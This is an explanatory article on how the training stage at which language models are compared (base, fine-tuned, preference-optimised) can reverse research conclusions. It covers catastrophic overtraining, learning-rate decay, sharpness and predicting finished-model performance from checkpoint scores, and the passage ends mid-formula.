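# How the Training Stage at Which a Model Is Measured Changes Research Conclusions

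## Training stages and what it means for a finding to reverse

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models that differed only in the schedule of the learning rate (the size of each update to a model's weights). The model that scored 0.8 points lower after pretraining scored more than a point higher after fine-tuning.

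A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers train these models in stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes the usual arrangement, in which each stage starts from the checkpoint (the saved weights) produced by the previous one. Researchers comparing two training methods therefore have to choose a stage at which to test the models, and which method looks better can depend on that choice.

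### The stages of a present-day pipeline

Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge, from trillions of tokens of mostly ordinary text. Training minimises the average of −log p(next token), so the loss falls when the model assigns more probability to the token that came next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The family's pretraining mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76 per cent from web pages, 14 per cent from academic PDFs and 7 per cent from program code. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in a worksheet.

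Midtraining keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data. For Olmo 3 it used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 per cent of the pretraining amount, with a large share of synthetic mathematics, code and question-and-answer pairs alongside better-quality web pages. In *K2-Horizon* it uses about 1.9 trillion tokens and also lengthens the text the model can process at once. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that the term has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised with general data, and treat "continued pretraining" as the limiting case with no general data. The newsletter Interconnects, in *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, classes midtraining as post-training, whereas Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of building the base model. They use "base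 model" to mean the model after pretraining and any midtraining, before it is trained to act as an assistant. That boundary is blurry, because the Olmo 3 midtraining mix already included some instructions with answers and some worked reasoning.

Post-training turns the base model into a finished one. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers typically compute the loss only on the answer. After SFT, the model replies to a request instead of continuing it.

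Preference optimisation then works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. In a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model in training, π, starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second, frozen copy, π_ref, serves as the reference. For a prompt x with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, training minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

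Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far π may move from the reference. The loss falls as π, compared with the reference, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The trained model gives answers closer to those the raters liked. Its answers become more correct or cautious only to the extent that the preferred answers in the pairs were more correct or cautious than the rejected ones.

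Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without example answers. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program grades each one, for instance by checking the final number or running the code, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. The trained model solves checkable problems more reliably. Researchers disagree about whether it can also solve problems that it could not solve before.

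The order of these steps varies, so "after post-training" does not refer to the same point in every study. Ettinger and colleagues ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, but they also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The post-training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which handles open-ended quality that no program can check.

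Training can continue after a model is released. A company may fine-tune the model on its own documents or customer conversations. Someone other than the developer usually does this customisation. Benign fine-tuning means customising a model on harmless data, such as school mathematics, without intending to weaken its safety.

### Comparing two training choices at two stages

The intervention stage is the training stage at which researchers make the choice they are studying, and the measurement stage is the stage after which they test the models. For example, researchers studying web-page filters intervene in pretraining, but they may test the base model, the SFT model or a version that a customer has fine-tuned.

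Let A and B be two models that differ only in the choice under study. For a measurement stage s,

D(s) = score of A after s − score of B after s,

with all training between the choice and the measurement identical for both. "Identical" can mean two things. Yano and colleagues tried the same list of fine-tuning learning rates on every model and kept the best rate for each, so the procedure was the same but the final settings were not. Their D(s) compares each model at its best. A single fixed setting would compare both under one recipe, and the answer could differ.

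Four patterns are possible between an earlier and a later stage. The scores in this table are invented.

| Pattern | A, base | B, base | D(base) | A, finished | B, finished | D(finished) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 52 | 47 | +5 | 74 | 70 | +4 |
| Fading effect | 52 | 47 | +5 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Delayed effect | 50 | 50 | 0 | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| Reversal | 52 | 47 | +5 | 70 | 73 | −3 |

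An effect persists if D, the difference between A and B, keeps its sign as training continues. It fades if the difference is present early and gone later, and it is delayed if the difference is absent early and appears later. It reverses if D changes sign, in which case a developer who chose between A and B by their early scores would have chosen the worse finished model.

Every model in the table improves with post-training, including the one that loses its lead. A rise or fall in one model's score is a change of level, which is compatible with any of the four patterns. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how well language models judge the authorship of texts, reports such a change. On a sensitivity scale where 0 means chance, the open model Apertus fell from +0.43 as a base model to −0.04 after SFT and stayed near zero through the remaining stages. This result describes the effect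 of SFT on one model and does not compare an A with a B, so it cannot be a reversal in the sense used above.

The two ideas are connected by simple arithmetic:

D(later) − D(earlier) = gain of A − gain of B.

In the last row of the table, B gains 26 points and A gains 18, a difference of 8 that more than cancels A's lead of 5. A reversal occurs exactly when the trailing model's gain exceeds the leading model's by more than the lead, so it depends on each checkpoint's post-training headroom, meaning how much the checkpoint can still gain from post-training.

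The length of the later stage matters too. *No Second Run* (2026), which compared checkpoints by their scores after SFT, found that base-model scores could not fully capture differences in post-training potential. For most of the models it examined, scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data, but the slope differed between models. Suppose A starts 3 points ahead of B, and B gains 2 points more than A for every tenfold increase in data. B catches up at 10^(3/2), or about 32, times the initial amount. Researchers who stopped at ten times the initial amount would still see A ahead by 1 point and would report that its lead had persisted.

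Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found a delayed effect in a controlled experiment. They took a partly pretrained model with 1 billion parameters and continued its pretraining for 500 million tokens, using ordinary web text in one branch and safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts) in the other. Both branches then went through the same SFT, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. After SFT, they were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. Both then went through the same DPO, on preference data that did not target safety, and refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. With the safety branch as A, D(DPO) − D(SFT) is 8.2 points. When reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task replaced DPO, refusal fell by 16.9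 and 6.1 points, respectively.

The sign of D technically changed too, because the safety branch began slightly behind. But a starting gap of about a point is weak evidence of a reversal, and a statistical test is needed to decide whether a change of sign is meaningful. The effect also depended on the dose. The 500 million tokens were about 1 per cent of the training that came before them. When Lu and colleagues added the same number to a checkpoint that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, the difference shrank to about half a point. The experiment shows that a test after SFT can miss a real difference, but it gives little reason to expect a difference this large from so few tokens in a fully pretrained model.

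### When the test changes along with the model

Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so researchers test them in ways that do not require it. One way is to compute the probability the model gives each answer option as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable option as its answer. For small models, which often score no better than chance on such questions, Ettinger and colleagues used a finer measure, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Another way is the few-shot prompt, which puts several solved examples before the new question so that the model continues the pattern. Assistants, by contrast, usually get the question as a chat message and write a reply, which a program or another model then grades.

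Many studies therefore change the tests at the same time as the model. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 models through four stages. It tested the base models on sentence-completion and multiple-choice tasks, and the post-trained models on solutions they wrote in full. In the experiment that opens this section, the score before fine-tuning is an average over seven question sets, and the score afterwards is an average over three different ones.

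Switching from likelihood tests to chat tests can by itself produce an apparent reversal. Suppose that, both before and after post-training, model A is better at recognising the right option and model B is better at writing out a solution. A will score higher when the base models are given likelihood tests, and B will score higher when the finished models are given chat tests. The published scores will look like a reversal, even though post-training didn't change which model was better at either task.

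Using the same questions at both stages is not quite enough, because one benchmark can give different scores under different protocols, as *No Second Run* reports. *Represented but misread* also gave each base model and its finished counterpart the identical plain prompt, which removes the difference in format. But a plain prompt, though natural for a base model, is unusual for an assistant whose recent training consisted largely of chat messages, so part of a measured drop may still reflect unfamiliar input.

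### Pass@k and attack success rate

Two measures recur in research on this subject. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a single sampled answer to one problem is correct with probability p, and the samples are independent, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, one sample succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and at least one of sixteen succeeds about 56 per cent of the time. A benchmark score is the average over problems, and the choice of k can change which of two models scores higher. In an invented test of two problems, model A solves one with probability 0.9 and never solves the other, while model B solves each with probability 0.2. At k = 1 the scores are 0.45 for A and 0.20 for B. At k = 16 they are 0.50 and 0.97, so D changes sign without any further training.

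The size of a difference depends on k in real data as well. Qi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on 40 billion tokens in a complete run with a checkpoint taken at 40 billion tokens from a longer run. The base models were 0.3 points apart. After the same SFT, on the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, the gap was 1.6 points on a single answer and 8.6 points at pass@16. (Their single answer is the one that the model produces when it always takes the most probable next token, so it is not exactly the formula with k = 1.)

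Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. If a model complies with 30 requests out of 200, the rate is 15 per cent. Lower is safer, so a positive D here means that A is the more dangerous model. The rate also depends on what counts as compliance. Lu and colleagues, who measured refusals instead, counted a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 300 characters. This crude rule agreed with a trained classifier on 97 to 99 per cent of replies. Still, the refusal rate and the attack success rate add up to 100 per cent only if every reply either refuses or complies. A base model may do neither and produce unrelated text, so researchers who treat every non-refusal as a successful attack will overstate how much harmful help it gives.

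### Why researchers often stop at an early stage

Much of the reason is cost. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of base training, most of them on 1,024 processors, and then about nine days of post-training, in which the developers ran stages several times to find good settings. To compare two pretraining choices in finished models, a laboratory would have to pay for the base training and the repeated post-training runs twice. As a compromise, Ettinger and colleagues put candidate midtraining mixes through a quick SFT before choosing among them.

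When separate teams handle pretraining and post-training, each also has reason to pass on the checkpoint that does best on its own tests. Researchers outside the laboratories can test only what developers publish. The developers of Qwen 3 32B, a strong open model, did not release its base version, so outside researchers cannot measure D at that stage. Some releases cover many more stages. For example, the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining, long-context training, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

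## Why better pretraining can give worse fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning usually damages part of what a model learned before, which researchers call forgetting. Some checkpoints forget much more than others under the same fine-tuning, so a stronger base model can end up worse after fine-tuning than a weaker one that forgets less.

### Why a lower loss can come with more forgetting

Let θ stand for the weights of a base model, L(θ) for its loss on pretraining text, and d for the total change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. If d is small,

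L(θ + d) ≈ L(θ) + g·d + ½ d′Hd.

Here g is the slope of the loss at θ, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how strongly the loss curves in each direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this expansion to explain forgetting. Long pretraining leaves the slope close to zero, so most of the increase in loss comes from the last term. That term equals ½κs², where s is the length of d and κ is the curvature in its direction. Forgetting therefore grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance moved.

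Pretraining lowers the loss L(θ), but nothing in its objective keeps the curvature κ low. In a hypothetical run, an earlier checkpoint might have a loss of 2.58 and a curvature of 1, and a later one a loss of 2.50 and a curvature of 2.

| Distance s | Earlier checkpoint: 2.58 + ½s² | Later checkpoint: 2.50 + s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.60 | 2.54 |
| 0.4 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 0.6 | 2.76 | 2.86 |

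The later checkpoint is the better base model, and it stays better after fine-tuning that moves the weights only a little. The two curves cross at s = 0.4, and beyond that distance the earlier checkpoint has the lower loss. Which checkpoint a developer should prefer depends on how far fine-tuning will move the weights, which depends largely on the fine-tuning learning rate.

The formula is reliable only for small steps. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that after a large step the real loss was well above the estimate. Watts and colleagues, using other small models and fine-tuning data, found that the estimate was usually too high. The formula also estimates only the loss on pretraining text, not how well a model learns the new task.

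### Catastrophic overtraining

Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints from across the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open 1-billion-parameter model, in *Amuro & Char*, an early study of this question. On some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the base model did not improve during pretraining, but later checkpoints still gave better fine-tuned models. The benefit of fine-tuning grew until about pretraining step 424,000.

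Springer and colleagues found that, beyond some number of tokens, further pretraining can lower a model's performance after later modification. They named this effect catastrophic overtraining. They fine-tuned six public OLMo-1B checkpoints, taken between 0.04 trillion and 3.1 trillion tokens, on two instruction datasets, Anthropic-HH and TULU. Anthropic-HH has 180,000 instructions, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and they used the preferred responses as answers for SFT. TULU is a mixture of 490,000 examples, of which they used a random 200,000. For each checkpoint, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that did best on AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with a fixed reference model's answer.

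The base model improved throughout pretraining. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its results were about the same as those of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. Fine-tuning on TULU also gave worse results once pretraining passed about 2.5 trillion tokens.

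The damage from longer pretraining depended on the task. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on those questions kept rising with more pretraining. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the longest-trained model's score fell below that of models with less pretraining.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens showed no such effect. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline at about 2,500. The larger model may have needed more tokens before it declined, or larger models may be less vulnerable, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

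The OLMo-1B checkpoints differed in learning rate as well as token count. They came from a single run in which the learning rate fell gradually, so the rate was lower at 3 trillion tokens than at 2.3 trillion. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15, 30 and 90 million parameters from scratch, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

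They first added random Gaussian noise to the weights of these models, without any fine-tuning, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on held-out web text. A fixed amount of noise raised perplexity more in models pretrained on more tokens. As the token count grew, the perplexity of the noisy models fell as long as the base model was improving faster than its sensitivity to noise was growing, and then it rose. With more noise, perplexity began rising at a lower token count, as the curvature argument predicts.

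Fine-tuning the 30-million-parameter models at a fixed learning rate produced the same U-shape. In practice, developers tune the learning rate, and a smaller rate can offset an overtrained model's sensitivity if the model still learns the new task well. Springer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the best rate for each target task. Longer pretraining eventually worsened web-text perplexity for four of the six tasks and performance on the target task for two. For one task, a test of social reasoning, neither got worse. Using a smaller rate than the best one could reduce the forgetting, but it would also worsen performance on the target task.

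Their theoretical model, a two-layer linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first, suggests why sensitivity grows. If each layer has width m and the noise on each weight has variance γ², learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise raises it by 2mγ²σ. When 2mγ² is 0.3, learning a feature of strength 0.5 lowers the loss by 0.25 and noise raises it by 0.15, so the network improves. For a feature of strength 0.2, the reduction is only 0.04 and the increase is 0.06, so the network gets worse. Only weak features remain to be learned late in training, so continued training eventually makes the noisy network worse. Language models are not linear, and the calculation explains the shape of the curve but doesn't predict when a real model would start to get worse.

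### Pretraining at a constant learning rate

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining because this reduces the final loss. Yano and colleagues tested whether this still helps after SFT. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion, each under seven learning-rate schedules. One schedule kept the rate constant after a short warm-up. The other six lowered it to zero or to a tenth of its maximum, either linearly, along a cosine curve, or only in the last quarter of training ("late decay" below). The table gives average benchmark scores.

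| Schedule | 1B, before SFT | 1B, after SFT | 8B, before SFT | 8B, after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 58.0 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Late decay to a tenth | 58.2 | 54.1 | 66.9 | 53.1 |
| Late decay to zero | 58.5 | 53.1 | 67.1 | 53.6 |
| Linear to a tenth | 57.7 | 53.4 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
| Linear to zero | 59.7 | 53.2 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Cosine to a tenth | 59.6 | 53.4 | 64.9 | 53.6 |
| Cosine to zero | 57.2 | 53.4 | 64.8 | 53.8 |

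Yano and colleagues compare the constant rate with the best decaying schedule at each stage. In the 1B model, the constant rate was 1.7 points behind before SFT and 0.3 ahead afterwards. In the 8B model, it was 0.8 behind and then 1.1 ahead. But the best decaying schedule before SFT was not the best one afterwards, and the reversal is larger if the constant rate is compared at both stages with the schedule that was best before SFT. In the 1B model, that schedule was linear decay to zero, and the constant rate went from 1.7 points behind it to 1.2 ahead. In the 8B model, it was late decay to zero, and the constant rate went from 0.8 behind to 1.4 ahead.

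The constant learning rate gave the highest pretraining loss at both model sizes, but not the lowest benchmark scores. In the 8B model, it scored higher than every linear and cosine schedule even before SFT, so at that size its ranking reversed after SFT only against late decay.

The table has one score per schedule and no error estimates, so a lead of 0.3 points could easily be noise. The better evidence is that fine-tuning shifted the comparison in the same direction in all six settings. When Yano and colleagues added midtraining, the constant rate went from 0.1 points behind before fine-tuning to 0.8 ahead after it at 1B, and from 2.1 behind to 1.1 ahead at 8B. When they trained the 1B model on 2 trillion tokens, it went from 1.5 behind to 0.7 ahead, or from 0.3 behind to 1.4 ahead with a further 500 billion tokens of midtraining.

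The change of benchmarks between the two stages could explain part of this. The midtraining experiment allows a partial check because two benchmarks appear at both stages. One is DROP, a reading-comprehension test given with five solved examples in the prompt both times. Two 8B models had a constant learning rate in pretraining, and one of them then had a decaying rate in midtraining. On DROP, the model whose rate stayed constant was 0.9 points behind the other before SFT and 3.8 points ahead afterwards. In the corresponding 1B pair, the constant-rate model was slightly ahead both times. The ranking can therefore reverse on an unchanged test, but here it did so only at 8B.

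The averages after SFT also don't show how much the results varied between benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 8B model with the constant rate throughout scored 54.7, while the model with decay in midtraining scored 34.5. Over the other six benchmarks, the decayed model was about half a point ahead on average. A developer who cared mostly about instruction following or general knowledge might have preferred it. Yano and colleagues stopped at SFT, so their results don't show whether the constant rate's advantage would remain after preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

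### Choosing stage by stage or on the final score

Yano and colleagues describe two ways to choose a model. Let P be a pretrained candidate, F a fine-tuning setting and F[P] the model that results from applying F to P. Choosing stage by stage means

P\* = the P with the highest base-model score,
then F\* = the F with the highest final score for F[P\*].

Choosing on the final score means searching over both at once:

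(P\*, F\*) = the pair with the highest final score for F[P].

The second search includes every model that the first one considers, so with exact scores it can never give a worse result. Based on the table above, a developer who chose stage by stage would pick late decay to zero for the 8B model and finish with 53.6, while one who chose on the final score would pick the constant rate and finish with 55.0. For the 1B model, the two methods give 53.2 and 54.4.

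When post-training is short, choosing the pretraining and fine-tuning settings jointly by final score need not take much more compute than choosing them stage by stage. With seven pretraining candidates and eight fine-tuning settings, both methods take seven pretraining runs. The stage-by-stage search adds eight fine-tuning runs and the joint search adds 56, but a fine-tuning run usually takes far less compute than a pretraining run. The difference can become large if each candidate has to go through a long sequence of SFT, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning.

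The joint search also finds the best base model for only one post-training recipe. A developer who releases a base model for others to fine-tune does not know which recipes those users will choose. Yano and colleagues recommend releasing models trained at a constant learning rate because they think these models adapt better in general, but they tested only one SFT dataset.

### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

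The leading explanation for these results is sharpness, meaning the overall curvature of the loss around a checkpoint. A simple case shows how the learning rate can limit sharpness. If the loss is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. Training approaches the minimum only if λ is below 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and if the curvature is higher, each step overshoots by more than the last. At a rate of 0.01 the limit is 200, so lowering the learning rate allows training to settle in sharper regions. Nobody has proved that language models follow this rule, because their optimisers rescale each update and use random samples of the data.

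The measurements mostly fit this explanation. Yano and colleagues estimated the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the loss's curvature over all weights) in their 1B models and found it two to three times higher when the learning rate decayed. Across schedules, sharpness correlated with the score after SFT at −0.709. With only seven schedules, that falls just short of the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

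In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) estimated the sharpness of public checkpoints from five language models by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant until a final decay, sharpness stayed flat through the constant phase and rose steeply once the decay began. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps on Anthropic-HH, forgetting also jumped at the start of the decay. They conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives catastrophic overtraining.

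Rofin and colleagues ran one direct test of the link between learning-rate decay and sharpness, and it did not support the link. They continued pretraining SmolLM3-3B for 2,000 steps in two runs, one with a constant learning rate and one in which the rate fell to zero over the second half. They expected sharpness to rise only in the run with decay, but it was similar in both and, if anything, fell slightly. They suggest that the runs were too short, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed them, and they acknowledge that their evidence does not establish causation.

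In the controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues, all models finished at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive, so the final learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. A longer run with gradual decay also spends more steps at low learning rates, which could reconcile the findings. It remains unclear whether the extra tokens or the extra steps at low rates cause the greater sensitivity.

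### Sharpness-aware pretraining

Watts and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence because they changed pretraining to reduce curvature. Their main method, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), starts each training step by moving the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. It computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low, but it roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

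They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters and fine-tuned each one at many learning rates. They compared models that had reached the same loss on the fine-tuning task, so that a model could not appear to forget less merely because it had learned less. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on program code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. SAM also reduced forgetting when the base models had the same pretraining loss, which counts against the explanation that it helps only by slowing pretraining down, as stopping early would.

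Simpler changes to the learning rate also helped. A higher peak rate gave a better balance between learning and forgetting, even when it worsened the base model. Decaying the rate over the last 20 per cent of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, but the shortest decay tested, over the last 5 per cent, gave the best results after fine-tuning. This is in the same direction as Yano and colleagues' findings.

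Watts and colleagues also tested a version that needs less compute on OLMo-2-1B, a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They ran 50 billion tokens of midtraining with either SAM or the usual optimiser. The SAM base model scored slightly lower, at 42.9 against 43.2, but it forgot 31 per cent less after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, 22 per cent less on another and 35 per cent less on instruction data. It also lost 40 per cent less when they compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The paper's results section reports a benefit on a fourth dataset, about music, but its conclusion reports none.

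### Weight decay and other remedies

Weight decay is a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss can also give a worse model after fine-tuning. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models on 140 tokens per parameter. The usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, 2.6088, compared with 2.6208 at 0.3 and 2.7064 at 1.0. After fine-tuning on six reasoning datasets, the 0.3 model had the best average performance of these three and the 0.1 model had the worst.

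Han and colleagues measured how well each model learned the new task, which they call plasticity, whereas the curvature formula describes damage to old abilities. They also explored different explanations. Stronger weight decay made information in the model's internal representations easier to separate with a simple classifier, simplified the structure of its attention layers and reduced overfitting to the pretraining data. Any of these effects might help a model learn, but the experiments don't show which ones matter. They do show that the best base model can fail to become the best fine-tuned model for more than one reason.

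Developers can also reduce the harm by changing how they fine-tune. Rofin and colleagues found that, among fine-tuning runs that had reached the same training loss, those with lower learning rates had forgotten less. They recommend the smallest rate that does not hurt performance on the new task. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, on OLMo-1B checkpoints, gradually replacing the pretraining objective with the fine-tuning objective, instead of switching at once, reduced the damage from overtraining. Mixing a fixed share of pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data also helped. The harm from long pretraining therefore comes partly from the abrupt change of data.

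Some post-training data can also be mixed into pretraining. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes four training pipelines that did this. After post-training and a further round of fine-tuning, these models retained more of what they had learned in post-training than models without the early exposure.

### Whether the effect holds in larger models

These studies agree that the lowest pretraining loss does not guarantee the best fine-tuned model. The evidence that decay or sharpness can make a model with lower pretraining loss worse after fine-tuning is good for small models and reasonable up to 8 billion parameters. It is much weaker for the largest current models, which none of the experiments included.

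The harm from additional tokens may be rare in large models. If the turning point depends on tokens per parameter and the OLMo-1B figure of about 2,500 also applies to larger models, a model with 32 billion parameters would reach it at about 80 trillion tokens, more than 13 times the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix. Both assumptions are untested. Springer and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter result is compatible with them but doesn't confirm them.

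Learning-rate decay seems to harm fine-tuning even without such extreme training. Yano and colleagues found this effect in an 8B model trained on only about 60 tokens per parameter, and Rofin and colleagues saw sharpness rise with decay in a model of the same size. For weight decay, however, the same setting was best both before and after fine-tuning in the largest model that Han and colleagues tested, which had 4 billion parameters. They caution that in very large or heavily overtrained models, the benefit of a lower pretraining loss may outweigh any loss of plasticity.

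All of these effects also depend on how far post-training moves the weights. The experiments used SFT, random noise or compression, and a long reinforcement-learning stage could move the weights by a different amount and in different directions. For now, the findings matter most to developers of small models, who often train on very many tokens per parameter to get the best performance from a model that is cheap to run.

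## Predicting the finished model from earlier scores

Base-model scores can favour the wrong checkpoint, as the learning-rate experiments showed, but a few reversals do not tell a developer how far to trust such scores in general. For that, researchers compare how a whole set of checkpoints ranks at two stages. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of checkpoint i, and there are n checkpoints without ties, then

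ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means the order is identical at both stages, and 0 means the early order does not help predict the later one.

### Checkpoints from a single pretraining run

*No Second Run* reports one of the most detailed comparisons. A team at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI trained 801-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, on 11.8 trillion tokens. To find out how well its checkpoints would perform after post-training, the team gave them a short SFT called Tiny-SFT. This used 6.33 billion tokens, with about 2 billion each of mathematics, science and code, and a small share of instruction following. For 23 checkpoints, the team then compared the average score on 22 benchmarks before SFT with the average on a different set of 13 benchmarks afterwards.

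Early checkpoints followed instructions poorly, so the team trained them for two epochs (passes through the SFT data) and later checkpoints for one. The team ranked the two groups separately. The rank correlation was 0.796 for the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.438 for the 10 later ones. In the earlier group, the checkpoint at training step 210,000 rose from sixth before SFT to first afterwards, and the one at step 159,000 fell from first to third. The table shows the later group in order of training.

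| Training step | Base rank | Rank after SFT | Base score | Score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225,000 | 10 | 10 | 64.05 | 69.62 |
| 240,000 | 4 | 9 | 65.08 | 70.33 |
| 243,000 | 9 | 8 | 64.59 | 70.54 |
| 255,000 | 8 | 7 | 64.72 | 71.43 |
| 270,000 | 1 | 6 | 65.26 | 71.86 |
| 285,000 | 2 | 5 | 65.22 | 72.01 |
| 300,000 | 6.5 | 3 | 64.90 | 72.49 |
| 315,000 | 5 | 2 | 64.93 | 72.53 |
| 330,000 | 6.5 | 4 | 64.90 | 72.04 |
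| 345,000 | 3 | 1 | 65.21 | 72.93 |

From step 240,000 onwards, the base scores stayed within 0.7 points of each other, while the scores after SFT rose by 2.6 points. Earlier in the run, between 4.1 trillion and 7 trillion tokens, the base score stayed near 61 while the score after SFT rose from 65.34 to 66.83. The team calls this false stagnation. Developers who watched only the base scores might have stopped training too soon or changed a recipe that was still working.

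In the published scores, ranking the checkpoints by training step alone gives a correlation of about 0.96 with their order after SFT in both groups. So later checkpoints quite regularly did better after SFT, but the base average had largely stopped reflecting this progress. This is a milder problem than catastrophic overtraining. The 801 team kept the learning rate constant throughout these stages, which may be partly why the fine-tuned models did not get worse. However, counting steps does not help in choosing between two different recipes.

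The team did not repeat SFT with different random seeds and advises caution about small differences between neighbouring checkpoints. The swap between steps 159,000 and 210,000 rests on gaps of about 0.6 points at each stage and could be noise. The steady rise over many checkpoints is better evidence. The change of benchmarks is the more serious weakness, since the base average may have flattened only because its tests were insensitive.

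Some evidence supports that explanation. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested base models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a fault in a real software project by running commands and editing files. Such tests normally require an assistant, so the researchers presented each session as a text log for the base model to continue, and took the first three steps of the log from a finished model's session. They gave the base model one hint if it repeated itself or submitted without editing anything.

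They ran this test on checkpoints from five training stages of their own 30-billion-parameter model. In three of those stages, the share of tasks solved rose by 2.2, 4.4 and 1.1 points between the two-thirds point and the end, while the average on conventional benchmarks moved by 0.3 points or less. In a fourth stage, when the developers lowered the learning rate and added question-and-answer data, the conventional average rose by 2.3 points and the share of tasks solved by only 0.7. A flat average on one set of tests is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped improving, even before any post-training.

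### Learning curves and other measures of headroom

Tiny-SFT gives a checkpoint's score after one fixed amount of post-training. To estimate what happens with more, the 801 team fitted a line to each model's scores during SFT on data from a single domain:

s(N) = b + k log₁₀(N/N₀).

Here N is the amount of SFT, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the score there and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. The team calls this property learning aptitude. The SFT needed to reach a target score s\* is N₀ · 10^((s\* − b)/k). If model A starts ahead of model B but B learns faster, the two lines cross at

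N = N₀ · 10^((b_A − b_B)/(k_B − k_A)).

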